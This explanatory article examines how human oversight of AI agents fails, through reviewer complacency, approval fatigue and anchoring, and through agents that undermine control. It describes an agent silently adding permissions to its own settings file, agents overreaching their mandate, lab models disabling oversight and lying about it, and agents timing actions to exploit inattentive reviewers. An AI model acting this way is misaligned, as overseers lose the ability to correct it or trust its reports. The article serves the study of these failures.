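# AI systems that undermine human oversight, and the human tendency to defer to them

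## What human oversight requires and the two ways it can be lost

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people monitor an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. Laws, company policies and product designs use it as a safeguard, usually by having a person check a system's output before it takes effect. The safeguard fails if that person stops checking. It also fails if the system misleads them or takes actions that no one has permitted.

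In an everyday example from software development, a developer asks an AI agent to fix a failing test in a company's payment software. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. This one can read files, edit them and run commands. It proposes changes to four files, adds a short summary of its work, and waits for the developer to press "approve". Three of the files contain program code. The fourth is a settings file that lists the commands the agent may run without asking, and the agent has added a line to it. The developer is the reviewer, the person who checks an AI system's outputs or approves its actions.

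### What the reviewer needs

The approval can protect anything only if the developer knows what the agent did, can judge whether it was right, can stop or reverse it, and controls the rules that set the agent's authority.

The developer sees a list of edited lines and a summary. The agent wrote the summary, so the two can differ. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents' reports concealed failures, and in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Agents also produce intermediate steps faster than a person can read them. If the summary omits the settings file, the developer has to find one added line among perhaps several hundred.

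Finding the line does little to help someone who does not know what it permits. Judgement takes knowledge of the software, attention and a willingness to refuse. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a person oversees a system effectively only with causal power over it, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. Self-control includes the ability to stay focused, which any normal person can lose during dull work. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk, whereas the developer in the example mainly wants the test repaired. Mitchell and colleagues point out that, with agents, the person who benefits from quick approval is normally also the one who must decide whether to give it.

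Overseers must actually be able to stop or reverse what the system does. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. In the example, the "reject" button works well for code edits, and the company can restore the old version even after an edit is approved. Neither rejecting nor restoring helps once a command has sent customer records to an outside server.

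Authority is what an AI system is permitted to do, as distinct from what it is able to do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between a system's permissions and its access in the second edition of the International AI Safety Report. An agent may hold a password that opens the live payment database but have permission to use only the test copy. If it can also edit the file that records its permissions, it can add commands to the list of those that run without a prompt, and the developer loses the chance to inspect or refuse them. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, ships with an automated check on risky actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists changes to the agent's own permission settings among the actions this check blocks by default.

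People also give this control away. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission prompts turned off.

European law covers most of these needs. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the human-oversight provision of the EU's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and interrupt the system. The article does not separately list control over the system's permissions. Neither do Sterz and colleagues, whose examples include a factory robot and a tool that assesses university applications, neither of which would normally be able to rewrite its own permissions. The legal duties do not apply yet. An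 amendment that postponed them entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For the systems in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit-assessment tools, the duties begin on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* from AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

### Oversight and control

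*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes "control" from "oversight", terms that regulators and researchers often use as synonyms. Control consists of operational measures that act before or during a system's use to prevent failures. Oversight either reviews what a system has done or works at the level of policy and governance; it detects failures, repairs them, or gives people reasons to avoid the next one. In the payment example, the list of permitted commands is control, and so is the approval prompt, because it can stop the change before it takes effect. A weekly audit of the agent's logs is oversight. An auditor who finds the added line has prevented nothing until someone removes it, which is why Manheim and Homewood hold that preventive oversight always depends on some form of control.

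The boundary between control and oversight depends on what counts as the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory line with a human quality inspector. If the line and the inspector count as one system, the inspection is part of its control, but if they count as two, the inspector oversees the line. "Human oversight" in the AI Act covers both control and oversight, as does the definition that Mitchell and colleagues use, which ranges from monitoring to overriding. The narrower terms are still useful for asking whether a safeguard can act before the harm. "AI control" is a separate term for the research field that studies how to keep AI systems safe to use even if they are trying to cause harm.

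Manheim and Homewood argue that all oversight depends on the ability to detect failures, and they are pessimistic about detecting them in a coding agent's work. Automated tests or formal proofs can check a code change, they write, but real-time human oversight of such changes "is not meaningful", because even the people developing a complex system often do not understand what a change will do. They argue this from the nature of software and offer no measurements. The claim seems right for a subtle fault in the three code files, since its effects may appear only months later in another part of the payment system, but it is too strong for the settings file, where a developer who looks can see that a request to repair a test gave the agent no reason to widen its own permissions.

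### Passive and active loss of control

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes loss of control as a scenario in which people no longer control one or more general-purpose AI systems and have "no clear path" to regaining control. It distinguishes between passive and active loss of control. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising meaningful oversight, either because a system's decisions are too fast, complex or opaque to follow, or because people trust the decisions and are not required to check them. Competition can push companies and governments to delegate more than they would otherwise choose. In active loss of control, the AI system itself undermines human control, for example by hiding what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down. It may do this because someone designed or instructed it to, or without anyone intending it.

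These definitions are meant for catastrophes, and one bad change to one company's software is far from that. Other definitions include less severe failures. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that this wording could plausibly cover systems already on the market, while the Safety Report's could not. The distinction between active and passive loss of control applies at either scale, since it concerns who or what causes the failure.

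Approval prompts are a clear example of how oversight can be lost passively. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are for safe commands, so that figure alone is weak evidence of inattention. But when the company had a single prompt swapped for a clearly dangerous command, 1,053 paid testers stopped it only 13.6% of the time. They did worse as sessions grew longer, which is consistent with approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes with approving many requests in a row.

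Automation bias is a related tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount evidence against them, and it does not depend on tiredness. It leads people to miss problems because the automated system did not flag them (omission errors), as when the developer skips the settings file because no warning appeared beside it. It also leads people to follow automated recommendations that are wrong (commission errors), as when the developer accepts the agent's advice to delete a security check it has labelled redundant.

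The clearest cases of active loss of control come from laboratories. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled the simulated oversight mechanism and, when confronted, made false statements about what they had done. Because the instruction strongly encouraged this behavior and the oversight was artificial, the experiments show that models can behave this way, but not how often they would in ordinary work. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They graded 19 studies on properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged active loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious weaknesses, above all in how far it applies to real deployment.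 The phrase is not an estimate of probability, and the systems in those studies date from mid-2025 or earlier.

### How the two combine

Nothing keeps these failures apart in practice. The catch rate, the probability that a harmful action is both examined and recognised as harmful, is a product of two numbers:

catch rate = P(examined) × P(recognised, given that it is examined)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the developer opens 90% of harmful changes and recognises the harm in 80% of those. The catch rate is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. For 90% of harmful changes to get through, a misleading summary would have to cut recognition from 80% to about 11%, which means deceiving an attentive person about lines in plain view. If the developer instead opens only 10% of harmful changes, the catch rate cannot exceed 10%, and at least 90% get through even with a clumsy summary or none. The system then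 needs much less skill because the developer opens so few of the changes.

The 2025 Safety Report notes that the minimum capabilities a system would need to undermine control rise as the safeguards around it improve. By the same reasoning, they fall as safeguards decay. An assessment of a model's skill at deception therefore depends on an assumption about how alert its reviewers are. Researchers tend not to examine that assumption. Uuk and colleagues, for example, exclude passive loss of control from their study, and the Safety Report mostly discusses active loss of control.

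Mitchell and colleagues argue that an agent could also exploit inattention by predicting what its overseer is unlikely to inspect, then choosing plans, explanations or timing that hide a problem. Outsiders might exploit inattention too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to induce approval fatigue or to show reviewers harmless-looking summaries.

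Approving fewer actions by hand does not necessarily reduce oversight, however. The same document cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve actions automatically more often and also interrupt the agent more often. The formula uses the chance that someone examines a *harmful* action. A developer who ignores routine prompts but interrupts when something looks odd may be more likely to catch such an action than one who reads the first fifty prompts and none after.

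### Error, overreach and deliberate subversion

The agent could have added the line to the settings file for several reasons. It may have mistaken the file for part of the test configuration. It may have overreached, adding the line to stop permission prompts from interrupting its test runs so that it could finish the job. Or it may have deliberately worked against its overseers, adding the permission so that the developer would not notice later commands. "Deliberately" here describes the action's function in the system's behaviour and assumes nothing about consciousness. Anthropic uses much the same division to explain why an agent might take a dangerous action, and adds prompt injection, in which the hostile purpose belongs to an outsider who plants instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads.

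The developer sees the same added line in each case. The repaired test does not help tell the cases apart either, because a coding agent can exceed its authority at any step while the task still passes as complete, as *SNARE* (2026) points out.

Much of the difficulty comes from ambiguity in the request. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) measures overreach against the user's "effective mandate", the scope of action that a reasonable user would understand themselves to have authorised. "Get the tests passing" doesn't fully define that scope, so an agent that misreads the request and one that reads it correctly but goes too far can take the same unauthorised actions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, found that in 39% of the episodes in which an agent exceeded the developer's request, the agent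 also misread the developer's intent.

The agent's own explanation of the edit is weak evidence. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that the reasoning an agent displays may not reflect what drove its actions, and an agent working against its overseers would do best to call the edit a mistake. The study of effective mandates scores an agent's actions separately from its honesty about them. But failing to mention the edit is also ambiguous, because an agent that mistook the settings file for test configuration might see no reason to report it. A pattern across many sessions would be more informative, particularly if the edits appeared only where nobody was likely to look.

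The developer does not need to know why the agent added the line to decide whether to approve it, because the line should be rejected whatever the cause. The cause does affect what the developer should do afterwards. A mistake calls for a correction, and overreach calls for firmer limits. A deliberate attempt to undermine oversight casts doubt on every earlier change that the developer approved based on the agent's own summary.

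## Why people check less when a system is usually right

By the time the coding agent adds a line to the settings file, the developer may have approved several hundred of its changes, nearly all of them sound. That record makes the developer less likely to open the file. A good track record lowers the catch rate by making people less likely to examine a harmful action. Over months, it can also make them less likely to recognise the harm when they do examine the action, because people lose skills they do not use. Researchers described much of this long before AI agents existed, mostly by studying control rooms and cockpits.

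### How a good record weakens the reviewer

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described most of the process in industrial plants. Engineers automate a plant because a computer can run it better than a person, then ask a person to watch the computer and take over if it fails. The operator also keeps the tasks the designer did not know how to automate. Automation removes the easy, everyday work that would have kept the operator in practice for the difficult work that remains.

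Attention usually declines first. Bainbridge writes that operators will not monitor automatic equipment effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long period. Human-factors researchers call this complacency, meaning that people monitor a system too little because they assume it is working. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, treat it as part of a feedback loop, in which each experience with a system changes how closely a person checks it next time. When a check finds nothing wrong, the next one seems less necessary, and people shift their attention to work that seems to need it more. Bad experiences have the opposite effect. In their experiments with an aid for diagnosing faults, the aid's failures affected people's behaviour more than its successes did.

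People who check less also lose situation awareness, their grasp of what a system is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who must suddenly take over from a computer has no time to prepare and acts on minimal information. A developer who returns after an AI agent has worked alone for an hour is in a similar position. They can read a line the agent added to a settings file, but they do not know which commands it has already run or what it was attempting when it made the edit.

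Rare faults are hard to spot even for someone who is trying. Bainbridge cites vigilance research from 1950 to argue that a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Automatic alarms are therefore needed, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Plants often made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a person can click an approval prompt without reading it.

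Physical skills deteriorate gradually without use, and so does the ability to recall how a process behaves. Bainbridge adds that people develop this knowledge only by using it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. She reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on the people monitoring them having once run the process by hand, which their successors would never have done. An operator who has to step in will probably face an unusual fault, which takes more skill to handle than normal operation. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

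Mitchell and colleagues apply the same argument to AI agents and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite research in which developers became mentally distant from the code they had to review and struggled to fix even simple problems in it. They also note that experienced developers over-rely on AI when they work slightly outside their expertise, for example in an unfamiliar programming language. Much of their evidence on skill loss concerns critical thinking and professional skill in general, so it makes a decline in the share of errors reviewers catch plausible but does not measure it.

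Bainbridge argued that monitoring a computer's decisions can be "an impossible task" even for a fresh, skilled and attentive operator. If a decision can be fully specified, a computer can make it faster than a person and take more factors into account, so the operator cannot verify in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate for the task, that judgement is a weak test of the computer's decisions.

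### The flight-simulation experiments

Bainbridge drew on other people's studies and ran no experiment for the paper. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (*Does automation bias decision-making?*, 1999) directly tested one part of the argument by giving people the same monitoring task with and without an automated aid. Skitka describes the method most fully in *Automation*, the project's final report to NASA.

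Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and map were always accurate. Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, missed six and gave a wrong instruction for the other six.

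| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 on which the aid was silent | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | not applicable |
| Correct responses, of the 88 ordinary events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students without an aid almost never missed the six unannounced events, so the events were not too faint to notice and the students were not simply careless. Having the aid made the difference. (In one passage the NASA report puts the aided group's accuracy on these events at 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six implies 59%. That fits the 41% error rate in Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), a news report on the published study.)

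Excessive faith in the aid does not explain the errors well. The students who had the aid guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still relied on it. Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. This fits one explanation Skitka offered to Aviation Today, that people put in less effort when they share a task, and that the other member of the team can be a computer. Skitka also suggested that people prefer whatever takes the least thought and tend to treat computers as authorities. The correlation cannot separate these explanations, because a student who had let the aid do the work for any of these reasons might well say afterwards that it had taken over responsibility.

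In the 1999 paper, students with the aid gave about five more correct responses over all 100 events than students without it. They gained about eleven on the ordinary events and lost about six on the twelve where the aid was silent or wrong. Part of that loss follows from the design, because students without an aid had no wrong instructions to follow. The abstract states that people without the aid outperformed those with it, but that was true only when the aid failed. The overall gain would make the aid worthwhile if every event mattered equally, but the aid would be very harmful if it handled routine radio calls and failed on engine fires.

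The students took part for course credit and could not crash anything, so their error rates are a poor guide to professionals' error rates. But professionals make these errors too. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit's alert system falsely reported an engine fire. Before the flight, the experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Virtually all of the pilots shut the engine down anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

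Mosier, Skitka and Heers also found that pilots explaining decisions they had made in simulated flights were likely to remember expected cues that had not been there. A reviewer's sincere report of having checked something is therefore weak evidence that they did.

Manzey and colleagues distinguish three reasons people follow a wrong recommendation from an automated aid: they don't look at all the information that would contradict it, they look but decide to trust the aid anyway, or they look without taking in what they see. The first seems to be the most common. In earlier experiments by Manzey's group, participants supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule with the help of an aid that diagnosed faults. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, between 21% and 75% of participants accepted it, depending on the experiment, and most of those had not checked everything they needed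 to verify it. Requiring people to open the relevant file would help those who don't check, but not those who look at the information without taking it in.

### Expertise and training

A second experiment in Skitka's NASA report tested whether training or working with a partner helps. In it, 144 students flew the simulation alone or in pairs. The researchers told one group that they could verify the aid's instructions and another that they must. They told a third group that they must verify, and also explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid.

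Neither a second crew member nor the word on the screen made a difference to either kind of error. Ordering people to verify did not reliably help either. Explaining the errors reduced commission errors to an average of 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 in the group with ordinary training. It had no effect on omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six, probably because a wrong instruction gives a trained person something to verify, while a missing alert does not. When the aid gives no alert, nothing reminds the person of the training, so they must already be watching to catch the problem.

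Later reviews of this research report that both experts and novices show complacency and automation bias, and that training does not easily remove either. Experiencing failures seems to work better than being warned about them. In the life-support experiments, participants who had seen the aid fail during practice were less inclined to accept its diagnoses without checking. This may help explain why Skitka's students missed so much despite being told the aid could fail, although they did encounter failures as the flights went on.

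Expertise can mean skill in the underlying task or familiarity with the automated system. Skill helps a person recognise a fault once they look, but familiarity with a reliable system may mostly give them more reasons not to look. A pilot who has flown thousands of uneventful hours with the same alert system has a lot of both kinds of expertise.

### When skipping a check is reasonable

People who stop checking a reliable system are not necessarily biased. Checks take time, and most of them find nothing. A check is worth making when

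probability of a fault × chance of recognising it × loss avoided > cost of checking

Suppose that one in 1,000 of the agent's changes contains a serious fault, that the developer would recognise 80% of such faults when checking, and that each missed fault takes 500 minutes to repair. Checking a change then saves an average of 0.001 × 0.8 × 500, or 0.4 minutes. If the check takes one minute, skipping it is reasonable, as long as the track record predicts the next case.

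With these figures, checking is worthwhile if the fault rate is above one in 400 or the loss is above 1,250 minutes. The settings file could easily exceed both thresholds, because a good record on code edits is weak evidence about edits to the agent's own permissions, and a bad permission could expose customer data. If the loss were 50,000 minutes, the check would save an average of 40 minutes even at a fault rate of one in 1,000, and reading one added line takes a few seconds. Skimming the code files is a sensible way to save time, but giving the settings file the same glance because the agent is usually right is the kind of over-reliance that the experiments found.

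It is harder to say whether Skitka's students were being unreasonable. The aid failed on 12% of events, and checking it took only a glance at accurate gauges on the same screen. But that glance took attention away from the joystick task, and the students lost nothing by missing an event. They didn't follow their instructions, but they may still have acted in their own interests. Similarly, when a developer spends the time on a check but the company or its customers would bear most of the loss from a missed error, the check may be worthwhile for everyone affected as a group but not for the developer.

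A good track record is also weaker evidence than it seems. Fifty changes without a fault are still compatible with a fault rate of nearly 6%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in 400, a developer would need about 1,200 changes known to be faultless. But a developer who has stopped checking counts every change as a success unless it visibly breaks something, so a hidden fault makes the record look better instead of worse.

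The chance of recognising a fault changes too. If the developer's skill fades until they would recognise only 20% of faults, the benefit of the one-minute check falls from 0.4 minutes to 0.1, and skipping it looks even more sensible. Each decision can be reasonable by this calculation, but together they produce a reviewer who could not catch a fault even when the stakes justified a careful look, which is Bainbridge's irony in economic terms. The formula leaves this out because it counts only the benefit of finding a fault today, and not the benefit of keeping the reviewer informed and in practice.

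### Approving an agent's actions

Coding agents have made this an everyday problem. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, compared with 97% in its August announcement.

Neither figure proves that the review was poor. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them and someone who never read them would approve 100%, a difference too small to be informative. The rise between March and August is also ambiguous, because the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands or the mix of users and tasks may have changed. A more useful comparison, from Anthropic, is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users evidently do push back when the question engages them. But people often reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, which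 has little to do with danger, so the gap does not measure how many harmful commands get through.

Measuring that requires commands known to be harmful. In an August test, Anthropic showed one such command to each of 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, away from their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only the text of the prompt was changed, so approving it would not run anything dangerous. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier behind "auto mode", Claude Code's automated check on risky actions.

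The testers stopped 143 commands (13.6%), while the classifier stopped 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. These figures imply that both caught 137 and both missed 110. If either the testers or the classifier could have stopped a command in this test, they would have stopped 943 in total, only six more than the classifier stopped alone.

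The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed flat. Approval fatigue may not account for the whole decline, since testers who click without reading reach the fiftieth prompt sooner. Fatigue also explains only part of the overall result, because testers were already approving about 83% of the dangerous commands early on. Shorter sessions or regular breaks could have restored some vigilance, but testers would still have approved most of the dangerous commands. The test does not show whether testers failed to read the commands or read them and missed the danger, although the company described the commands as clearly dangerous, which suggests that testers did not read them.

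Real users might do better than these testers because they have their own code and data to lose, or worse because they don't usually know that anyone is watching. The commands favoured the classifier, which is meant to block recognisably dangerous actions. It did somewhat less well in Anthropic's March evaluation, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. Users who read the prompt have an advantage in those cases, because they know what they meant by a request such as "clean up the PR" (tidy a proposed code change).

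Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the comparison, since it commissioned the test and sells the product. The announcement promoted auto mode's productivity gains alongside the safety results and explained why the mode would become the default for new sessions on several subscription plans from 14 August. A large gap on a simple measure is still evidence that people clicking through prompts in an unfamiliar environment make poor reviewers. But the test does not show that a careful reviewer would do worse than the classifier, and Anthropic does not claim this. In March it wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action, and in August it still recommended that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a company runs on.

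The announcement also includes evidence from real use. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in each session that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action of at least production-level severity, such as deleting rows from a live database, that the user had not explicitly requested. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%. Because these sessions were real work, the objection that the testers had nothing at stake doesn't apply to them. But users chose their own mode, so those who approved commands manually may have been doing riskier work, and the comparison leaves out sessions that no system flagged.

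### How scrutiny changes during a session

Anthropic's test recorded one decision from each person, so it cannot show how someone's scrutiny changes as they work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied this in people working with a coding agent. They began by interviewing 12 regular users of generative AI. One described examining the system's work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another said that a citation to a non-existent article had shocked them into checking again. Some deliberately checked less on work that mattered little, which is broadly consistent with the cost formula. Others realised only afterwards that they had been checking less.

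In the experiment that followed, 36 people completed six short Python programming tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a visible failure for another, and code with a silent defect for the third. The visible failure caused a set of automatic checks to fail, with a comment that exposed the problem, while the code with the silent defect passed the same checks. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

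Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the study had results. In 65 of the 71 cases they went beyond the compulsory checks, but often by rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, code meant to total a customer's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example, or even running a sensible test with a cancelled charge, would not necessarily have revealed this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have revealed it, because the balance should have been zero.

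In most of the cases where participants missed the defect, they had not produced evidence that could reveal it. They produced such evidence in 35 of the 71 cases (49%) and recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 (86%). In the other five, their output showed the fault but they did not realise it, which resembles Manzey's looking without seeing.

Participants had little sense of when they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained in the code and they had rated their confidence, they rated it four or five out of five. The time they spent was a better sign of whether they had caught the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes where they did not, though they presumably spent some of the extra time repairing the code.

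Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. Between the rounds, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had done, and one participant said that an unexpected failure had made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly. Participants made extra checks about as often in both rounds, but were better at recognising what the checks revealed in the second. Practice with the format may account for some of the improvement. Such feedback is rare in ordinary work, where a silent defect can take months to surface and nobody tells the reviewer that they approved it.

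A visible failure on its own had a less certain effect. Overall, participants caught 39% of silent defects before encountering a visible failure and 40% after. But the timing may have mattered. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. If so, one good result was enough to make people less watchful again. The second figure comes from just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive.

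Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the study's silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Those with less Python experience were not correspondingly less confident. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to how many defects people fixed. If that pattern holds, using agents more does not make people better at reviewing the agents' work, and losing programming skill through disuse would make them worse at it.

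These were short exercises with planted defects and little at stake, and one participant gave the low stakes as a reason for not trying harder. Detection also ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. The contrast between silent and visible failures is more robust, and it supports Bainbridge's 1983 recommendation that automatic systems "should fail obviously". She argued that automatic controls can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control.

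### When people rely too little

People also ignore automated help that would have improved their decisions. Researchers call this disuse, and it appears in experiments where participants answer before seeing the aid's answer. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators kept making the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer. She also knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual.

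The same person can distrust a system and still depend on it. The students in Skitka's study underestimated their aid's reliability but still followed most of its wrong instructions. The pilots who shut down an engine because of one alert said afterwards that one alert was not enough reason to do so. Asking reviewers how much they trust an AI system may therefore reveal little about how closely they check it.

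How much people defer also varies with what the system does, but not in a consistent direction. In a study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, described by Manzey and colleagues, wrong information hurt performance more when the aid also recommended a response than when it only described the icing. But in a study using a simulated process-control task, participants checked the diagnosis for longer when the aid would act by itself unless they vetoed it, though differences in time pressure and practice make that result hard to interpret. In their own first experiment, Manzey and colleagues found automation bias whether the aid only diagnosed a fault or also carried out the repair. A company therefore cannot assume that giving an agent more authority will make its reviewers either more or less careful.

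Feeling accountable also matters, though perhaps employers can't easily impose it. When Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable for their performance in simulated flights, it had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. This was an analysis after the fact, and conscientious pilots may be more inclined both to feel responsible and to check. If feeling accountable does make people check more, naming the developer as the person responsible for every approved change would do little unless the developer already felt accountable.

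## How an AI's advice and explanations shape the reviewer's judgement

A developer who reads the line added to the settings file may still approve it. Suppose the agent explains in its summary that the line lets the tests run without interruption. The developer sees that the line fits this explanation and presses "approve". The first term of the catch rate, the chance that someone examines a harmful action, is intact because the developer did read the line. But the agent's explanation has lowered the second term, the chance that someone who examines the action recognises the harm.

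### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency of a first number, opinion or proposal to pull later judgements towards it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974. *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence* (Requarth, 2026) collects experiments showing that professionals anchor too. German legal professionals who rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence moved it towards the number they rolled. Estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience anchored on manipulated listing prices as heavily as undergraduates did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the estate agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement.

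A dice roll carries no information about the right criminal sentence, so a judge who moves towards it at all is making a mistake. An AI system's recommendation usually is informative, so a reviewer should give it some weight, but a reviewer who gives it too much may feel no different from one who gives it the right amount.

Requarth also distinguishes noticing that a suggestion is wrong from noticing that one's sense of the problem has shifted. A developer could reject the agent's wording for the new line and write a neater version, but still treat a question about permissions as a question about tests. Expertise in software helps more with the wording than with the framing, and warnings may not help with the framing either. In one experiment Requarth describes, people wrote essays on contentious issues with biased autocomplete suggestions. Their attitudes shifted toward the suggestions,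 most of them did not notice, and warning them beforehand made no difference.

### The Anthropic trial

People usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). On this view, the agent writes the code and runs the numbers, while the expert decides what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, 2026) tested that assumption in a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates cause and effect.

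Each participant played the lead analyst for a fictional farming cooperative and worked with Claude Code for about an hour. The cooperative subsidised an advisory service for its farms. Participants had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend extending it to every farm or ending it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3–4%. Because farms had chosen whether to join, participants needed assumptions to separate the service's effect from other differences between farms.

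*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four analytical decisions that came before the recommendation, each with two defensible options. Participants could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. They could compare farms' levels of productivity, with adjustments, or how productivity changed over time (difference-in-differences). They could assess all member farms or only the enrolled ones, and they could weight farms equally or by production.

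For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent received this lean in hidden instructions, which also told it to stay honest, never falsify data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the participants guessed that the agent had been assigned a lean.

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's side 86% of the time. That figure overstates how often the agent made the difference, because someone who ignored it entirely would still have landed on its side half the time. The trial's main measure therefore compares how often people chose an option when the agent favoured it with how often they chose it when the agent favoured the alternative:

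86% − 14% = 72 percentage points

Assuming nobody picked an option just to defy the agent, the coin flip determined about 72% of these decisions. In the other 28%, participants would have made the same choice whichever way the coin fell.

| Effect of the agent's lean on the chance of... | Estimate (percentage points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| choosing an option in the four analytical decisions | +72 | < 0.001 |
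| making the recommendation the agent favoured | +17 | 0.069 |
| making a recommendation at odds with one's own estimate | +23 | 0.110 |
| abandoning a side already taken | +53 | < 0.001 |

(A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the lean really had none.)

Anchoring explains part of this result. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, notes that on 77% of decisions the agent took a side before the participant had. Many participants probably had no opinion yet. On 39% of decisions they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But anchoring on the agent's opening proposal cannot explain why participants who already held a view, and so had an anchor of their own, gave it up 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. They may have found the agent's argument convincing or decided that the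 point was not worth a dispute, and the trial cannot show which.

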